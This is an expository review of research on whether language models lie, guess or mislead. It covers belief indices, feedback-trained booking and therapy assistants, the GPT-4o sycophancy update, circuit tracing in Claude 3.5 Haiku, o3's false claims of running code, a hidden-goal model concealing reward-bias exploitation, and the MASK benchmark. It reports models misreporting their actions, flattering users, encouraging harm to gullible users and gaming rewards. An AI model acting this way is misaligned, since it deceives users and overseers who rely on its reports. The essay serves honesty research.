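An assistant that states the opposite of what it believes gets the same low index as an honest one. The index is designed this way because a liar's claims depend on the liar's beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do, though the correlation has the opposite sign.

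In Marketplace, the index rose by 0.285 after training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues calculated this on the original scenarios, which mix complete and incomplete data sheets. The assistant's claims were therefore less closely connected to its measured beliefs overall, but we can't tell from this result how much of the change occurred where the assistant lacked the fact.

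More basically, the index can be undefined when an assistant lacks the facts. If an assistant knows nothing about any of the cameras and gives each a probability of 0.5, the standard deviation is zero and the index is undefined. The same happens if the assistant says yes to everything, as in the last row of the table, because there are no negative claims to compare. Training for satisfaction pushes an assistant towards saying yes in this way. The formula also has no value for "I don't know", since every claim must count as yes or no.

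Small differences in belief make the index calculable but don't solve the problem, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the differences. Suppose the four beliefs are 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49, and the assistant says yes to the first two cameras and no to the others. The correlation is 1 and the index is 0, its best possible value, although the assistant is practically guessing. The index measures whether a model disregards the beliefs it has, so it can't detect the problem when a model with no beliefs answers confidently.

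Another test by Liang and colleagues has a similar difficulty. They used BullshitEval, their set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant, and kept only scenarios whose prompt stated a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risks. They compared the model's belief in the drawback with whether its reply disclosed it. The index was 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, close to the maximum of 1. But all the drawbacks were true and stated in the prompt, so a competent model should be nearly certain of every one. Because its beliefs would hardly vary, it could disclose nine drawbacks out of ten and still score close to 1. They also report correlations of −0.48 and −0.13 for these models, which are ten times too large to match the index values.

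### Reading a belief from one digit

To measure belief in Marketplace, the researchers asked the model whether a product had the feature and told it to reply with 1 for yes or 2 for no. They calculated the belief p from the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its reply. This is an easy way to get a graded answer, and the earlier GPT-4 results on multiple-choice questions give some reason to trust it.

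The question allowed only yes or no, although the classification of the assistant's claims included "not specified". A model that detected missing information in the data sheet still had to divide its probability between the two answers. A probability of 0.5 could therefore mean that the sheet lacked the information or that the model had conflicting evidence. Even 0.8 might be reasonable for an unspecified feature, since a television with 4K resolution often has HDR. A "not specified" option would have shown more directly whether the trained assistant still detected that information was missing.

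The probability of a digit can also depend on things other than the product. Wen and colleagues' starting model usually answered B, and a model might likewise favour the digit 1. If this raised every belief by the same amount, the correlation would not change, but a preference strong enough to outweigh the data sheet would make the measurement useless. Training a model to answer yes to customers may also make it answer yes to the researchers' question, in which case p would partly reflect what the model claims, not only what it believes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

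The index is also in tension with the definition of belief as a state that tracks the truth and guides what a model does. A high index means that p has little connection with the model's claims, and if p guides nothing else either, it is a poor candidate for a belief. To show that the trained assistant still believed its data sheet, one would want some other behaviour that depended on it, such as advice about which accessories to buy.

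### Labels on which people disagreed

Liang and colleagues also used a language model, o3-mini, to label replies for four forms of bullshit. Empty rhetoric is fluent language without substance, and weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement. Paltering means misleading people with literally true statements, and an unverified claim is a confident assertion without evidence. All four became more common in Marketplace after training, with the largest reported increases in paltering (57.8%) and unverified claims (55.6%).

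To check the labels, the researchers showed people 30 conversations from BullshitEval, and ten people judged each conversation for each label. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The o3-mini labels matched the majority verdict in 70 to 90% of cases, but that verdict is a weak standard because the people judging hardly agreed with each other.

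Part of the disagreement may come from the study's design. Participants saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the information the assistant had received, so they couldn't reliably tell whether the reply left out an important fact. In a second study, 300 people saw o3-mini's reasoning and agreed with its verdicts about 90% of the time, but the researchers concede that the reasoning probably influenced them.

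The low agreement is a good reason to distrust precise figures for paltering or weasel words. It matters less for the rise from 20.9% to 84.5%, which depends on the simpler question of whether the assistant said a product had a feature.

### Booking assistants and gullible users

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the model had the facts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to produce more conversations like the first group and fewer like the second.

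In one setting, the model had to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events with a tool that always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings if the assistant mentioned it. Through training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. These claims are contextual falsehoods, because the model's prompt contained the error message and an instruction not to provide false information, or something similar. This is about the strongest evidence a transcript can provide that the model knew its claims were false.

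One reply combined a known falsehood with a guess. After an error while looking up a film festival, the trained assistant said that it had retrieved the information and that a weekend pass cost $50. The error message directly contradicted its claim to have retrieved the information. The assistant had no information about the price, so the $50 figure was a guess, much like answering yes when asked about an unspecified feature.

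What the model knew is less clear in the study's therapy conversations. Some simulated users gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs or shouting at their families. Even when only 2% of users rated the assistant well this way, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others sensible advice. It identified them from notes in its prompt, such as ones describing them as gullible. The model could clearly give sensible advice, but this doesn't show that it believed its advice to the 2% was bad.

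A follow-up experiment weakens the explanation that the model was deliberately exploiting users. The researchers replaced the notes about gullibility with notes about favourite colours, so that users who liked red rewarded harmful encouragement and those who liked blue didn't. The model learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than before. It only needed to find a detail that predicted the ratings, which required no concept of vulnerability.

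Williams and colleagues also gave trained models a private space to reason before replying. Some of the reasoning was consistent with a plan to manipulate the user, but more often it was distorted to justify the behaviour that training had rewarded. A model that justifies bad advice this way may leave no written sign that it knew the advice was bad. The experiment used simulated users and a booking tool that, unrealistically, never worked, so it shows that training can produce such behaviour but not how common it would be in a real product.

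### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related problem occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

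The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, most automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. Users' approval failed to reveal the problem, although OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

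OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" suggests that the model was insincere, but neither of OpenAI's statements reports any measurement of what it believed. Much of the behaviour was encouragement, which isn't true or false in the way a factual claim is. The episode shows what can happen when a company rewards user approval, but it provides no evidence that the model believed something other than what it said.

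### Persuasion and factual accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both persuasion and accuracy in a much larger experiment. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change their minds. The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

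In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot based on Llama 3.1 wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the chatbot's effect on opinions by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the chatbot to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not significantly increase persuasion.

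Best-of-N chooses among replies the chatbot can already write and doesn't change what it knows, so the loss of accuracy came from the choice. This doesn't show that the chatbot knew the chosen claims were false, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the accuracy of its claims but not its beliefs.

Replies with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and the reward model chose replies that contained more of them. The falsehoods themselves may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of accurate ones. That would fit the results for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which made over 25 checkable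 claims per conversation when told to concentrate on information, 62% of them accurate, and fewer than 10 otherwise, 78% of them accurate.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a way to separate a model's commitment to an answer from its belief in it. The model rates how defensible its final answer is and, separately, how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers could collect both ratings before and after training. If commitment rose while the stated probability stayed the same, that would support Liang and colleagues' view that training can change what a model is willing to assert more than what it believes. But the stated probability is also an output that training can affect, and at least one of the paper's prompts tells the model to answer incorrectly. To follow that instruction, a model needs some idea of the correct answer so that it can avoid it, unlike an assistant whose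 data sheet lacks the fact.

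## When a model knows that its answer is wrong

Liang and colleagues could compare the assistant's reply in their simulated shop with its data sheet. Most questions people ask a language model come without a data sheet, and anything the model has learned about the answer is somewhere among its billions of parameters. In these cases, the same wrong answer can arise in three different ways.

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a customer that a camera is waterproof. The information may be missing, because nothing in the assistant's prompt or training indicated whether the camera was waterproof. It may be unused: the assistant saw the camera's manual in training and would answer correctly if the customer asked for the water-resistance rating, but the manual had no effect on this reply. Or the reply may contradict the information, because the correct fact was active as the assistant wrote the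 opposite. Only contradicted information makes the reply resemble a lie. (An assistant with a mistyped data sheet has information, but none that points to the truth, so here it counts as missing.)

Rewording a question helps to show whether a model lacks the information, since a model can't keep answering a hard question correctly without knowing something about it. But rewording can't show whether a model that has the information failed to use it or contradicted it, because in both cases the model may answer correctly when asked another way. To find out, an investigator needs to know whether the information had any effect in the run that produced the false answer.

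| Information about the truth | Same question in other words | Rest of the run that produced the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Right no more often than a guess | No effect of the true answer |
| Unused | Often right | No effect of the true answer |
| Contradicted | Often right | Reasoning, advice or internal activity that depends on the true answer |

The false answer alone may not reveal such an effect. An assistant that says yes to please customers will say that every camera is waterproof, even if it knows which ones are.

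### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can look for such effects by tracing the steps inside the model. A model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, most of which have no recognisable meaning on their own. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, introduces a replacement model that approximately reproduces this activity using "features", units that are mostly inactive and often respond to a single concept, such as Texas. Researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how features promoted or suppressed one another in producing a particular word.

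Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed one step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested the result on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento, so the information about the state clearly affected the answer in this case.

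They then compared Haiku's written working on an easy and a hard calculation. For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, as it had written. But Haiku can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation.

In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards from 4. Features for 4 and for division by 5 promoted a cosine beginning with 0.8, and suppressing those features moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, Haiku's working consistently arrived at those instead. When the problem used the square root, Haiku computed 8 and reached the correct answer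 whatever the user suggested.

Haiku did not need to know the cosine for any of this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says Frankfurt would call the unaided guess bullshitting, and that label seems right for the number. The hint gave Haiku a target but no information about whether the target was correct. The claim about the calculator is harder to classify, because a model could represent that it has no calculator. Lindsey and colleagues did not establish whether Haiku represented this.

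In another of their cases, a model had information but failed to use it. They asked Haiku to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result. Haiku wrote "BOMB" and began to give instructions before it refused. Separate processes had supplied the letters, and the model had not combined them into a word in advance. Even after Haiku had written the word, it did not connect it with the request for instructions. When the researchers activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, Haiku could refuse immediately, so it already had the ability to refuse.

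As an example of a model concealing information, they used a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. It had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself, and training had also penalised it for mentioning these biases. A feature representing the biases was active in all 100 test conversations. When the researchers suppressed the bias-related features, the probability that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. The information therefore influenced what the model wrote, although Anthropic reports that the model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked. This is much closer to lying than the cosine example is, although reluctance is not the same as a false denial.

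The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The replacement model is imperfect. The graphs also don't explain why the model's attention moves information from one place to another, so they can't show why Haiku used the hint. Each graph took hours of human work, even for a short prompt.

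These limits make the method better at finding information than at proving its absence. A successful intervention on the Texas features is good evidence that Haiku used them, but the failure to find a calculation is weaker evidence that none took place. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that Haiku might, for example, have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most likely to be near 1 or −1.

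### How a familiar name suppresses "I can't answer"

The same study found part of the mechanism that determines whether Haiku admits ignorance. The researchers tested Haiku with a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "Pickleball". When they asked which sport he plays in the format of a chat with an assistant, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

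In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features are active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, while features for well-known people and known answers suppress them. Michael Jordan's name activates the known-answer features, which suppress the default refusal, so Haiku answers "basketball". Lindsey and colleagues tested this by activating the known-answer features during the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

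The researchers expected that activating the unfamiliar-name features would make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, but this was not enough. They also often had to change features far more than they vary naturally. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

This mechanism can also fail without interference from researchers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Haiku said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, who worked on the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Haiku also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

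So Haiku's apparent knowledge of its own ignorance may partly be a judgement about how familiar a name is. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether Haiku has any deeper awareness of what it knows. Their experiment also doesn't show whether the title of a real Karpathy paper was missing from the model or present but unused. Testing that would require asking about his papers in other ways. But nothing in the graph suggests that Haiku had retrieved the right title and chose a wrong one instead.

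### False accounts of how a model got its answer

Asking a model how it reached its answer may not reveal whether it knew better. For example, to add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of features to estimate that the sum was around 92 and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Haiku described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

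That account was false, but Haiku probably had no better one to give. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process that gives it no description of the method it has learned. Haiku apparently had no information about its own method, even though it had information about the sum. A model can therefore give a correct answer and then produce bullshit about how it got there.

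In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce reported a more troubling case in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version of OpenAI's o3 that Transluce tested often said that it had run Python code to get an answer, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned this, it made up more details to defend the claim. In one conversation, it said that it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

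One of Transluce's hypotheses is that o3 made up stories about running code because it could not see its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models did not carry their private reasoning over from one turn of a conversation to the next. If a user asked how o3 had obtained a number, the model could see the number and its previous reply but not the reasoning behind them. It therefore lacked the information needed for an honest account, and running code was a plausible explanation to give instead.

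This could explain why o3 defended its claims, but not why it first said that it had run code, because o3 could still access its reasoning for that reply as it wrote it. The claim may have come from imitation, since o3 learned to write from text by people, and a human programmer could truthfully say that she had run a script on her laptop. Training that rewarded right answers may also not have checked whether o3 described its method truthfully. Either explanation could hold whether or not o3 considered the truth and decided to hide it.

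A model's written reasoning can be better evidence than a later explanation, because the model produces the reasoning before the reply. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller model, to give the result of some code by carrying out the algorithm exactly as written. They argue that when a model without written reasoning falsely claims to have done such a task, it is hard to tell whether the claim is a hallucination, flattery or deliberate deception. They describe some of o3-mini's reasoning as intentional deception, though they also suggest other hypotheses and ways to test them. The late version of o3 that planned to break its promise in Højmark and colleagues' experiment is a similar case.

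If a model writes in its reasoning that it has not run the code and then tells the user that it has, the reply contradicts information that was available in the same run. If the reasoning doesn't mention the truth, we can conclude much less about what the model knew, because a model can leave out something it knows as easily as something it doesn't. Haiku's working for the cosine, for example, mentioned neither the guess nor the backwards calculation.

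### Right answers that a model never gives

The experiments so far concern single conversations, but *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured on a larger scale whether models contain facts that they don't express. The researchers used about 1,700 questions with a single answer that is hard to guess, such as who wrote a book, who someone married or which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers added the correct answer if it had not come up.

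They define knowledge of a fact by comparing every correct answer with every wrong one. The score K is the share of these pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. For external knowledge, the ranking comes from the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. For internal knowledge, the ranking comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal activity. If the probe ranks answers better than every external method, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

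One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Of the six different answers in the comparison, two were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer.

| Method of ranking | "Volvo Buses" | "Volvo" | "BMW" | "BMW Group" | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of giving the answer | about 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 3 of 8 |
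| Probability of calling it true | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 5 of 8 |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma was therefore very likely to answer BMW, although its internal activity contained enough information to rank both correct answers first. Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Across the three models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40%, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave a correct answer.

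The probe might have learned to recognise answers that a model gives readily, rather than correct answers, because its correct training examples were the models' own preferred answers and its wrong ones came from random sampling. But that would have counted against answers that the model never gave, so it can't easily explain the 7.2%.

A high ranking can still reflect only modest knowledge. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, which rates the answer as slightly more likely to be wrong than right. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added to the candidates the correct answers that the models had failed to produce. They avoided larger models because of the cost, so we can infer little from their figures about the size of the gap in the much stronger models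 that people now use.

This kind of hidden knowledge also meets only half of the earlier definition of belief. It tracks the truth, but the experiment does not show that it guides what the model does. It is good evidence that the model had information it did not use, but it does little to show that the model was lying about Volvo.

### Confident errors on questions that a model can answer

Some hidden knowledge is less deeply hidden. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions that a model answers correctly in one setting and wrongly in another. The researchers asked three models of similar size each question six times, each time after a few example questions and answers. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the models answered about 66% of the questions correctly all six times and about 30% wrongly all six times. The researchers treated the first group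 as known and the second as unknown, then asked the models the known questions again with different introductions.

Between 4% and 6% of the known TriviaQA questions now received wrong answers, as did between 7% and 14% of the known questions in a second set, Natural Questions. Introductions that were not misleading could also lead to wrong answers. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

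To check that the models still contained the known answers, the researchers used steering: they calculated the average difference in internal activity between correct and wrong answers, then added it to the activity while the model answered new questions. Steering supplies no facts, so it should mostly help when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13 to 21% of errors on known questions and 5 to 7% on unknown ones.

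The difference supports the distinction between missing and unused information, but the two groups don't match that distinction exactly. Steering failed on most of the known questions and worked on some of the supposedly unknown ones, either by luck or because the model had the answer after all. Gekhman and colleagues' results make the second explanation plausible. If a model can fail 1,000 times on a question even when its internal activity ranks the correct answer first, six failures don't prove that the answer is missing.

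Models are also sometimes certain when they make these errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how certain models were when they gave a wrong answer to a question they could otherwise answer. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how little the meaning varied across repeated answers. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated correct answers from errors, and between 10% and 40% of the errors were above it.

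These errors were not just random. Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA overlapped by 27% between two quite different introductions, one imitating a child with a school project and the other describing two students in a test, compared with about 4% for random selections of the same number of errors. The problem also persisted in a model with 27 billion parameters. Models with further training to follow instructions were more confident in their errors. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

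Simhi and colleagues call a model's errors "dishonest" when it knows the right answer, because what it says doesn't match its internal knowledge, but that word is too strong for what they measured. Someone who calls a friend by her sister's name by mistake also contradicts what he knows, and he isn't lying. Showing dishonesty would require evidence that "polar bear" was influencing Llama while it wrote "Arctic fox". The steering experiment shows only that the right answer could be recovered.

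### Errors that look like true recall

If a model's internal activity reliably differed between true and false answers, investigators could identify unused and contradicted information without repeating any questions. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this. It reports that simple directions in a model's internal activity separate facts the model is about to recall correctly from those it is about to get wrong, even when the surrounding text changes.

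In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that such signals mostly show whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. For example, models learn to associate Barack Obama with Chicago. This association helps them complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead them to state falsely that he was born there. If both answers come from the same association, the model's internal activity may look the same for each.

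To test this, the researchers gave 12,293 incomplete factual statements to Llama-3-8B and a Mistral model of similar size. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the name of the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant that the error depended on associations with the subject, and a small change meant that it didn't, as when a model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston says she was born in Portland. In Llama, 1,406 errors depended on such associations and 7,381 did not.

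The researchers then tried to detect each kind of error. They measured success as the probability that a detector rates a random error as more likely to be wrong than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama, methods based on internal activity, output probability and the subject's popularity scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on errors without a strong association, but between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors with one.

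Training the model to decline questions had the same problem. After training on errors that involved no strong association, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those on which an association had misled it. This was close to the 29.5% it declined of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated misleading associations much like true facts. Training directly on errors that involved an association raised the share of such questions it declined only to 33%.

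Some of the similarity follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They selected one group because its errors depend on the subject, and correct recall depends on the subject too. They acknowledge this, and got similar results when they interfered with other parts of the process. They did not test whether a model that said Obama was born in Chicago could have named Honolulu in answer to a different question, so their associated errors may include both cases where the model lacked the right answer and cases where it had the answer but didn't use it.

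The result doesn't directly contradict the claim that models have hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues compared different answers to the same question, while Cheang and colleagues tried to tell right answers from wrong ones across many questions. A probe might score Honolulu above Chicago when given both answers but fail to flag Chicago as wrong when given it alone. But the result is evidence against treating a signal of confident recall as a signal of truth. An investigator who did so might conclude that a false answer was an honest mistake because the signal was present, or that the model was hiding something because the signal was absent, when the model was only guessing.

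Associations caused only 16% of Llama's errors, but these errors were more common in answers about popular subjects, where users might be least suspicious. They accounted for 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular, as measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. Haiku's answers fit this pattern, since it was wrong about Karpathy, who is famous, and replied that it did not know the obscure researcher.

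### Asking a model to check itself

Long before these studies, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models whether their answers were right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), they showed a model a question and a proposed answer and measured the probability that it would call the answer true. Larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy fairly well when the questions were in a suitable format. The team also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they knew it, but these predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

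In the same year, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, including their own. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and larger models were generally better at criticising their own work. But the measurements suggested that even large models left relevant knowledge out of their critiques, so a model may have detected a flaw that its critique did not mention.

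Later work confirms that asking a model to check an answer can reveal information that asking it to give one does not. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, asking the model whether an answer was true ranked answers better than using the probability that the model would give them, for every model and kind of question. For the Volvo bus, this check moved "Volvo Buses" from last place to joint first. But "BMW Group" got the same score, 0.980, so a user could not have used the check to decide which answer to believe. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number worked poorly.

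More capable models don't necessarily admit ignorance more often. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's results on PersonQA, an internal test of facts about people. OpenAI's o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for the older o1. If both figures are shares of all the questions, o3 left about 8% unanswered and o1 about 37%, and 36% of o3's answers were wrong compared with 25% of o1's. OpenAI says o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct ones and more false ones. It shared few details of the test, but the figures are consistent with o3 knowing more than o1 and also being more likely to guess.

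Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that the most capable models respond more consistently when asked in different ways. This is encouraging for self-checking, because a model's judgment of an answer means little if it changes with the wording of the question. But a model can be consistently wrong. For example, one that firmly associates Obama with Chicago could wrongly approve Chicago as his birthplace every time.

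A model also needs knowledge to recognise its own mistakes. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) had models fill in a missing detail, such as the part of New York that a martial arts fighter comes from, and then tested whether they could detect the false statements this produced. The models detected a larger share in areas where they knew more of the correct answers. Self-checking therefore works worst where a model lacks information, because one that doesn't know where the fighter comes from has little reason to reject "Brooklyn".

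## Definitions of deception that require a known falsehood

An assistant that guesses wrongly about a camera can mislead as many customers as one that contradicts a correct specification it has. Under the usual definition, only the second can be lying, because the first has no true belief to contradict. Some tests of honesty in AI models likewise count only statements that contradict what the model believes. Philosophers, AI researchers and lawyers have proposed alternatives that don't require the speaker to know the truth.

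### Lying and deceiving in philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person with the intention that they believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing that he is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner still lied.

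Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Deceiving requires success, so a man who tries to mislead guards about where his comrade is hasn't deceived them unless they come to believe something false. It doesn't require a statement, since a person can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday, and a true statement can also deceive.

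The uninformed camera assistant neither lies nor deceives under these definitions, because it doesn't believe that the camera lets in water. But some philosophers think these definitions are too strict. Suppose Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. This is deception under Thomas Carson's definition, because Michael intentionally caused a false belief that he did not hold. Seana Shiffrin similarly argues that people who are agnostic about a claim but assert it without qualification are lying. Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe.

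These definitions work better for a person who is guessing than for a program. If a model can make assertions but has no beliefs, everything it asserts is a lie under Sorensen's definition, even its correct answers. Carson's definition avoids this result because it covers only false beliefs that the speaker intended to cause. But training can make an assistant more misleading without giving it any such intention.

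### Belief and intention read from behaviour

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) formalizes the philosophical account using structural causal games, which model how agents' information and decisions affect one another. Under its definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something that is false and that the deceiver does not believe.

One approach identifies beliefs and intentions from what an agent does in different circumstances. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. The test for intention is whether the agent would still have chosen the same action if the effect had been certain to happen anyway.

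Under this test, an assistant that calls every camera waterproof, regardless of the data sheet, has no belief about whether a given camera is waterproof. Whether it deceives depends on whether it makes the claim in order to get customers to believe the camera is waterproof. That is hard to establish if the assistant has learned only that making the claim scores well.

### How MASK compares a statement with a belief

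*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) directly measures lying in 30 models. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a claim known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that pressures the model to answer falsely. Most examples also include neutral questions, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote, to find out what the tested model believes. A model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts.

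Suppose that one example concerns a camera, and the model has no stable belief about whether it is waterproof. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model to answer customers for a shop that badly needs to sell its stock. The model says that the camera is waterproof.
2. In separate conversations without this pressure, they ask the model three times whether the camera is waterproof. It answers yes, no and yes. For a yes-or-no claim like this one, they also ask two indirect questions.
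3. Another language model reads the replies and records which answer each one gives. Because the neutral answers conflict, the researchers classify the model as having "no belief".
4. They do not count the statement to the customer as a lie.

This is the right classification on the traditional definition, but the example still affects the model's honesty score. The score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples on which the model lied. An unsupported claim therefore raises the score as much as an honest answer does. For example, a model might have stable beliefs about 40 of 100 questions, lie about 20 of those 40, and make up confident answers to the other 60. Its honesty score would be 80%, but it would be 50% if the researchers left out the 60 questions on which the model had no belief.

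The table shows the published results for four of the models. The "neither" column is calculated from the other figures and includes evasive answers and refusals as well as cases where the model had no belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 78.6% |
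| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 23.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, has the best honesty score in the full results, although it was explicitly honest less often than any other model. It rarely lied, largely because it seldom both held a stable belief and gave a clear answer that contradicted it.

Ren and colleagues checked for this problem in an appendix by removing the examples on which a model had no belief. The tendency for models with more training compute to score worse on honesty then became weaker, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts. Part of the apparent decline in honesty therefore came from small models having fewer beliefs to contradict.

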